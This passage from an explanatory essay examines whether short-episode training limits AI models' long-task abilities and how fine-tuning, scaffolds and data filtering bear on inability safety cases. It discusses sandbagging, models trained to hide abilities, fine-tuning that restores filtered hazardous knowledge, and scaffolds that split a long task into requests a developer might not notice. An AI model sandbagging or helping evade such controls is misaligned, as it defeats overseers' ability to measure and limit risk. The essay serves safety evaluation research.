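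*SokoBench* gives some independent support. Its puzzles have deliberately simple layouts, but the models' performance fell consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves. Giving the models a conventional planner to work out the moves helped only modestly, though it should have helped a great deal if planning had been the main difficulty. *SokoBench* suggests that the models may have struggled to count characters and keep track of positions.

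Some failures that look like a lack of planning are therefore failures to carry out a plan, and a small addition may fix them. One possible example is SWE-Gym's smallest student, which got stuck in loops much less often after its fine-tune. A model that repeats a useless command because it has just written the same command may well be self-conditioning, although Pan and colleagues did not test for this. The fix in Sinha's experiment, however, was much larger than an agent fine-tune because it included reinforcement learning for reasoning.

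### Does skill at short tasks carry over to longer ones?

If long tasks only require more of the same steps, training on short tasks should help with long ones. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, tested this with tasks that had the same rules and required the same kind of reasoning but differed in the number of actions. They found that greater length alone made training unstable. In longer tasks, the agent seldom found a complete solution by trial, and it was hard to tell which actions had caused a failure. Barak and Edelman predicted a similar difficulty.

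*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes two ways to make tasks effectively shorter: letting agents combine several actions into one, and dividing the goal into subgoals. According to its plain-language summary, both made training more stable and improved results in Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often do longer ones without further training. This counts against the general argument that their skill stops at roughly the length of the training episodes.

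WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a third-party summary of the study, reports that a model trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45. The summary attributes this to greater accuracy at each step, as the reliability formula would suggest. It adds that the models struggled when a puzzle required a solving technique that was absent from their training.

Another experiment found much less carry-over. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters had to complete workflows of 4, 8 or 16 steps, with 20 tasks of each length:

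| Training of the 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Workflows of 4 steps only | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Workflows of the same length as the test | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Before training, the model chose the correct next action in 36% to 43% of the single-step tests but almost never finished a workflow. The formula also predicts almost no completed workflows when accuracy per step is this low.

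However, the formula fails after training. If reliability stays constant, a model that completes 95% of four-step workflows should complete about 90% of eight-step ones and 81% of sixteen-step ones. The trained model completed 25% of the eight-step workflows and none of the sixteen-step ones. It seems to have learned to do four-step workflows but not to continue beyond them. It was trained to copy correct examples, whereas Kim's agents learned from their own attempts, which may explain part of the difference. The model was also very small, and the experiment did not test whether a larger one trained on short workflows would do better.

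*h1* (2025) shows mathematically why developers might start training on short tasks and gradually lengthen them. In its simplified model of reinforcement learning, the data needed to learn a task of *H* steps directly from its final outcome grows exponentially with *H*, because almost no attempts earn a reward. Starting with short tasks avoids this. But the proof assumes that the skill needed at step *j* improves only when the training tasks are at least *j* steps long. Practice on shorter tasks makes the model more likely to reach step *j* without a mistake, but does not teach it what to do there. The proof therefore supports gradually lengthening the training tasks, but gives no reason to expect that training on short tasks alone will be enough.

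Agents may learn habits from the later parts of a long attempt that they can't learn from the early parts. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) trained student agents on stretches of different lengths from a teacher's trajectories. Students trained on short stretches gave up too early, while those trained on the longest ones kept working when there was nothing useful left to do. Intermediate lengths worked best. The short stretches often left out the points where the teacher recovered from an error, checked its work or changed its strategy. If a student's persistence depends this much on its training data, at least part of that persistence probably comes from the fine-tune.

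Some fine-tunes do target much longer tasks. *KLong* (2026) trains an agent for tasks too long for a normal context window or time limit. It uses supervised training on long trajectories cut into pieces, then reinforcement learning with increasing time limits. The paper reports that the agent clearly outperformed strong competitors on very long tasks. Because the training also included reinforcement learning on long attempts, this result doesn't show that a few hundred trajectories would be enough for such tasks.

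The puzzles and workflows in these experiments get longer mainly by adding more steps of a familiar kind. A project of several weeks can require other kinds of work. Suppose the programmer who fixed the refund bug spends two months turning her household program into an accounting system for small shops. In the fifth week, she may realise that refunds, cancelled orders and returned deposits are all the same kind of event, and that the design she chose in the first week can't represent it. She then has to form the new concept, work out which earlier decisions depended on the old one, and keep the rest of the project consistent while she replaces the old concept.

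Completing a 50-step repair does not show that an agent can do this. If Christiano is right that most planning is short-range thinking about long-range questions, reliable execution may account for much of the work even in her project. But he left open how far forming new concepts and slowly building understanding can be broken down into short-range thinking. METR's tasks can't settle that question, because even a 16-hour task is only two working days for one person, and its goal is clear from the start.

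## What must an argument from short-episode training show about elicitation?

Skill at short tasks does not always carry over to much longer ones, so a developer could hope to make a model safe by keeping every training episode short. But developers, customers and thieves can add things such as scaffolding or fine-tuning after the original training, so any argument that the model is safe has to cover those additions too.

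### The premise that is easy to leave out

Written out in full, the capability-limitation argument looks like this:

1. The developer trained the model only on short episodes.
2. Such training does not make a model able to complete long tasks.
3. No scaffold or fine-tune within a stated budget would make this model able to complete them.
4. A certain harm can happen only if the model completes long tasks.
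5. Therefore, within that budget, this model will not cause the harm.

Barak and Edelman's reasoning about rare rewards supports premise 2. Premise 3, the elicitation premise, needs separate evidence. Without that evidence, the conclusion applies only to the model at the end of training, with no scaffold, and hardly anyone uses a model that way.

The argument needs this premise whether the addition reveals a skill or teaches one. Suppose fine-tuning on 500 trajectories turns the model into an agent that can break into a company's network over two days. Premise 2 was false if the model already had the skill and true if the fine-tuning taught it, but the agent can steal the company's data in either case.

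The difference still matters when a developer chooses protections. A hidden skill might also appear in response to an untested prompt, so restricting fine-tuning may not be enough. A developer can more easily keep out a skill that comes from the trajectories by controlling who can fine-tune the model and on what data.

The premise also needs to specify a budget for additions to the model. Without a limit, it would be false for almost any model, because someone with unlimited money could keep training until the original model hardly mattered. The budget also has to be above zero, or the premise wouldn't cover additions at all.

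### What a failed attempt at elicitation can show

The natural way to test the elicitation premise is to try hard to elicit the ability and see whether the attempt fails. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* examines what such a failure proves. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper limit on how badly a model could score on a measure of risk in a particular setting. Evaluators choose the measure, build a similar but safer task, elicit the best performance they can on it, and extrapolate to the real risk. A limitation argument has to show that a model can do no more than a certain amount, which is considerably harder than showing that it can do at least that much, as an ordinary benchmark score does.

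Redwood Research separates two uses of elicitation. One is to put an upper limit on what people could achieve by modifying the model or building a scaffold around it. The developer employs a red team to play the attackers, and the reliability of the result depends on how the team's ability compares with that of real attackers. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outmatches any lone terrorist, but no team outmatches everyone who works on open models. The other use is to put an upper limit on what the model might do by itself if something in real use brings out behaviour that the tests missed.

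Evaluators have two main methods for this second purpose. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with every request, including those the released model would refuse. To rely on its score, they must list the reasons it might do worse than it could, such as reluctance to do harm, a habit of imitating people, or *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming). They must then show that the helpful-only training removed most of these behaviours and that the rest are unlikely. The training could plausibly remove a general reluctance to do harm, which would show up throughout training, but it is less plausible that it would remove sandbagging that occurs only on the few most important tests.

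A model trained on short episodes may underperform simply because it has had no training on long tasks. Helpful-only training on single replies would not change that. METR found that GPT-4 base completed few tasks when prompted, but a score like that is not necessarily the limit of what a model can do.

The other method is to fine-tune the model for the specific ability. Evaluators then have to assume that whatever holds the model back on the test also holds it back on the training tasks, that the training gives underperformance a worse score, and that the optimisation removes the underperformance. All three assumptions are harder to justify for long tasks. Demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them, and they may show a strategy that doesn't suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants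 did, so a model that learned to imitate the humans might do worse than it could with its own strategy.

Redwood Research also raises a possibility that is a particular problem for the short-episode argument. A model that keeps what it learns on the job in an internal memory might acquire this ability over periods of days and generalise it to a month, without being trained for that long. Developers might be unable to train it to show the month-long learning it already has, because the usual training methods for such models become unreliable over very long sequences. The difficulty of long training is the main reason to expect that a short-episode model lacks long-range skill, but in this case it would also make a failed fine-tune poor evidence that the skill is missing.

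Evaluators can check their methods on models whose skills researchers have deliberately hidden, as in the password experiments. This check can show that a method recovers a level of skill the researchers have already seen, but not that it would find a higher one.

Because elicitation is imprecise, evaluators add a safety margin by setting the threshold well below the level of ability that would be dangerous. METR's example evaluation protocol includes a margin because the developer may improve the agent before the next round of tests, and because malicious or reckless outsiders may improve it too, especially if they steal the weights. METR's 2024 measurements suggest that a modest margin might be enough for a model with competent post-training, but not for one without it. METR therefore recommends fine-tuning a model for instruction-following and basic agency before evaluating it, a step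 that matters even more for a model trained only on short episodes. METR also cautions that there may be more room for easy gains on dangerous tasks than on its test tasks, because OpenAI had probably done less to optimise its models for the dangerous ones.

### How much training restores filtered knowledge?

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on one limitation claim. They tested whether a model that had never read about a hazardous subject would remain ignorant of it after someone tried to teach it. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8% to 9% of the total. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on biology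 questions where they could not compare the possible answers.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This took 17 hours on two processors and used about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had usually failed within several hundred steps. Filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best of those safeguards tested in the same experiments.

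The study by O'Brien and colleagues is a good model for testing the elicitation premise, because it specifies the ability, the budget and the comparison. The filtered models could still answer well when the prompt included a paper's abstract that contained the answer. None of the study's defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with such a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues add that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run a hundred could cheaply run thousands more. They think good training data may be the real obstacle for an attacker. The dataset they used, together with its companion datasets and tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make.

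Later experiments measured restored knowledge differently and had mixed results. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute and removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Fine-tuning it to match an unfiltered model took 13 times as many tokens as fine-tuning a model whose medical knowledge they had tried to remove after pretraining. However, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, so the protection does not grow in proportion to model size.

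In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and found much weaker protection. At about one billion parameters, training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles was enough to bring the filtered model's predictions of such articles up to the unfiltered model's level. Adding regular training steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting medical text raised the number of tokens needed to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, but still only about one token for every 10,000 in pretraining.

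The results of 100,000 tokens and 305 million tokens could both be right, because the models, subjects and measures differed. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style and vocabulary, which probably takes far fewer examples than learning to answer questions about specific facts. How strong a limitation claim looks can therefore depend on the measure, so the elicitation premise has to state which measure matters for the harm.

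The filtering method carries over to planning much better than the encouraging result does. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge. Planning skill is closer to a general tendency, since it is spread across many kinds of ordinary writing and no list of terms would pick it out. A developer could remove records of agents at work, but an agent fine-tune would then train the model on the same kind of records.

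An attacker could also easily find the data, since large sets of agent trajectories are public. A scaffold that puts a plan in the prompt would work much like the abstract that contained the answer. The short-episode argument depends on the training method not rewarding persistence. That is a weaker barrier than removing text, so the argument needs at least as demanding a test.

### Elicitation in safety cases and company frameworks

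A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes it as an established technique in safety-critical industries, where developers maintain the case from the start of a system's development until the system's retirement. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an *inability* safety case as an argument that an AI system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The short-episode argument could serve as an inability safety case.

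Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such a case for cyberattacks. Their template lists the ways an attacker could use the model, turns each into tasks that evaluators can score, and sets limits that the model must not exceed. It also includes an explicit claim that the evaluators brought out the model's abilities, which serves the same purpose as the elicitation premise.

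How much effort evaluators must put into elicitation depends on the attacker. For the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues expect several rounds of work on prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Evaluators may stop when the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further effort brings diminishing returns. Ideally, no known method would still predictably bring a large gain.

The template also lists "defeaters", which are ways the case could be wrong. For example, other people may keep their best scaffolds secret, or a government may have a private collection of software vulnerabilities that is better training data than the evaluators can get. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative limits to protect against both. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses their template to examine how much confidence such a case deserves when some doubts remain.

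OpenAI made a similar assessment before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good data and a seven-figure dollar budget, but could not train such a model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. For cyberattacks, they trained the larger model on 264 security challenges and tested it on harder ones and on simulated networks.

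The training produced only a small improvement on the professional-level challenges, within the margin of error. On the simulated networks, the model completed nothing without hints. Supervised training on successful attempts by another OpenAI model did not help, and no other method added more than four points. The gains in SWE-Gym were much larger. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent, so the easy gains had probably already been made. A short-episode model would not have had that training, so its developer could not assume that fine-tuning would add as little.

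Most of the remaining failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. These are weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, and expensive training did not fix them. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training set was fairly small and their scaffolds simple, so another team might have done better.

Such findings apply to one model at one time. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

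That level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. The April 2025 version has research categories for abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for regular tracking, and OpenAI commits to developing better ways to elicit them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* lists long-range autonomy and sandbagging among these categories, and quotes the policy as treating any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. This caution is sensible, but it means a single disappointing test cannot provide the upper limit that an inability argument needs.

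According to Fortune (2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler was glad overall to see the policy updated, but objected that the same version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning can supply a missing ability, testing only the original model leaves out an important case. In May, OpenAI (2026) still used the policy as the foundation for explaining how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. By August it was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

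### An assessment of a hypothetical short-episode model

Suppose a developer removes agent records from its pretraining data and then post-trains a model on single replies, scoring each one separately. It claims that the model cannot carry out a network attack that would take a skilled professional eight hours. To test this, evaluators first have to decide who might try to give the model the ability and what those people could spend:

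| | Developer | Customer | Thief of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why they might do it | To build a better product | To automate work, or to attack someone | To attack someone |
| Access | Weights, staff and private data | Prompts, their own scaffold and a fine-tuning service | Weights only |
| Trajectories | 100,000 from its strongest agent | 5,000 | 300,000 public ones and 5,000 on security tasks |
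| Computing budget | $10 million | $20,000 | $5 million |
| Kinds of training | Supervised and reinforcement learning | Supervised only | Supervised and reinforcement learning |

These figures are illustrative, but some have real counterparts. SWE-smith used about 5,000 trajectories, SWE-ZERO published 300,000, and $5 million is within the range that Wallace and colleagues assumed.

The evaluators build 120 private tasks on simulated networks, half of which take a professional about two hours and half about eight. The elicited model gets 20 attempts at each task, because a real attacker may keep trying. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20. The evaluators also combine fine-tunes with scaffolds, since a combination defeated every defence in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

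The danger begins at eight-hour tasks, but the developer's claim passes only if the model also fails at two-hour tasks, which leaves a fourfold margin. If reliability per step is constant, SWE-smith's full fine-tune multiplied the length of tasks its student could complete by about 2.9. The margin would cover one later improvement of that size, but not two, which would multiply the length by more than eight.

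The evaluators can stop refining prompts and scaffolds when further work brings diminishing returns. That rule could end fine-tuning too early, because the gains in Shen and colleagues' experiments slowed but did not stop. For fine-tuning, the evaluators should use the attacker's whole budget unless the model reaches the eight-hour threshold sooner.

They should also record how far each attempt gets. When a single mistake makes an attempt fail, a model can become much more reliable at each step and still complete almost no long tasks, even though it could be close to becoming a dangerous agent.

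Finally, the evaluators need to know that their elicitation methods work. To test them, they can take a model that completes eight-hour tasks, train it to hide this ability, and apply the same methods. If they can't recover the ability, then their failure to elicit it from the short-episode model is little evidence that the short-episode model lacks it.

The developer's claim would gain real support if the methods worked on that comparison model but no version of the short-episode model completed a two-hour task or made much progress on one. Some doubt would remain, because a model that failed all 60 two-hour tasks could still be able to do up to about 5% of such tasks, at the 95% confidence level.

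If the model completed several eight-hour tasks, that would disprove the claim for anyone with the budget used to get that result. If only the budget of someone who stole the weights was enough, the developer could still make the claim about customers, but it would have to show that nobody can steal the weights. If the model completed some two-hour tasks but no eight-hour ones, there would be no margin left, and the developer would need other safeguards because the next improvement in scaffolds might be enough for the eight-hour tasks.

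### What defenders of the argument can reply

Some defenders will accept that elicitation can improve a short-episode model but expect Christiano's "headwind" to survive. As evidence, they can point to SWE-smith's student, which still got stuck on long attempts after training on 5,000 trajectories, and to gpt-oss, which kept stopping too soon after much more expensive training. If a short-episode model remains worse than one trained on whole tasks, even after both receive the same additions, then avoiding long episodes could delay dangerous abilities or make them more expensive. That would be a benefit even if the elicitation premise fails for some budgets.

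The benefit is relative, however, and it shrinks if an attacker can easily get a better model elsewhere. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models for a similar reason. They also warned against relying on comparisons alone, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each added only a little.

Another reply is that a fine-tuned model is the product of a new training setup and needs its own assessment. This is fair when someone uses reinforcement learning on two-day tasks, since the episodes are then no longer short. It is much less convincing for an ordinary agent fine-tune, which scores one predicted token at a time, as pretraining does. That is still short-episode training by the argument's own definition. A defender who excludes it must appeal to the content of the trajectories, and so concede that short episodes alone do not keep a model from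 learning long tasks. Also, a developer can assess its own fine-tunes and those of its customers, but someone who steals the model has no reason to assess theirs for safety.

Access controls give defenders a stronger reply. If a developer keeps the weights secure and refuses to fine-tune the model on agent records, customers cannot make most of the additions in the table. Goemans and colleagues would call this partly a control argument, because they reserve "inability" for what a system cannot do even without safeguards. The developer can combine inability and control arguments, as long as it also provides evidence that the controls work. Access controls are less effective against scaffolds. A customer can run a scaffold on their own computer and send the model one step at a time, much as the system for the million-step puzzle did. The developer would see short, separate requests and might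 not notice that they belonged to one long task.

Defenders are also right that no test can cover every possible scaffold. Demanding one would rule out inability claims about any model, even a very weak one. The elicitation premise only needs to set a limit that holds for a stated budget and the methods available at the time. Redwood Research proposes repeating the evaluation as new methods appear, which works while the developer controls the weights and can restrict access if the result changes. A developer cannot take back published weights, so Goemans and colleagues expect a safety case for an open model to account for developments further in the future. Its margin would have to cover years of other people's improvements.
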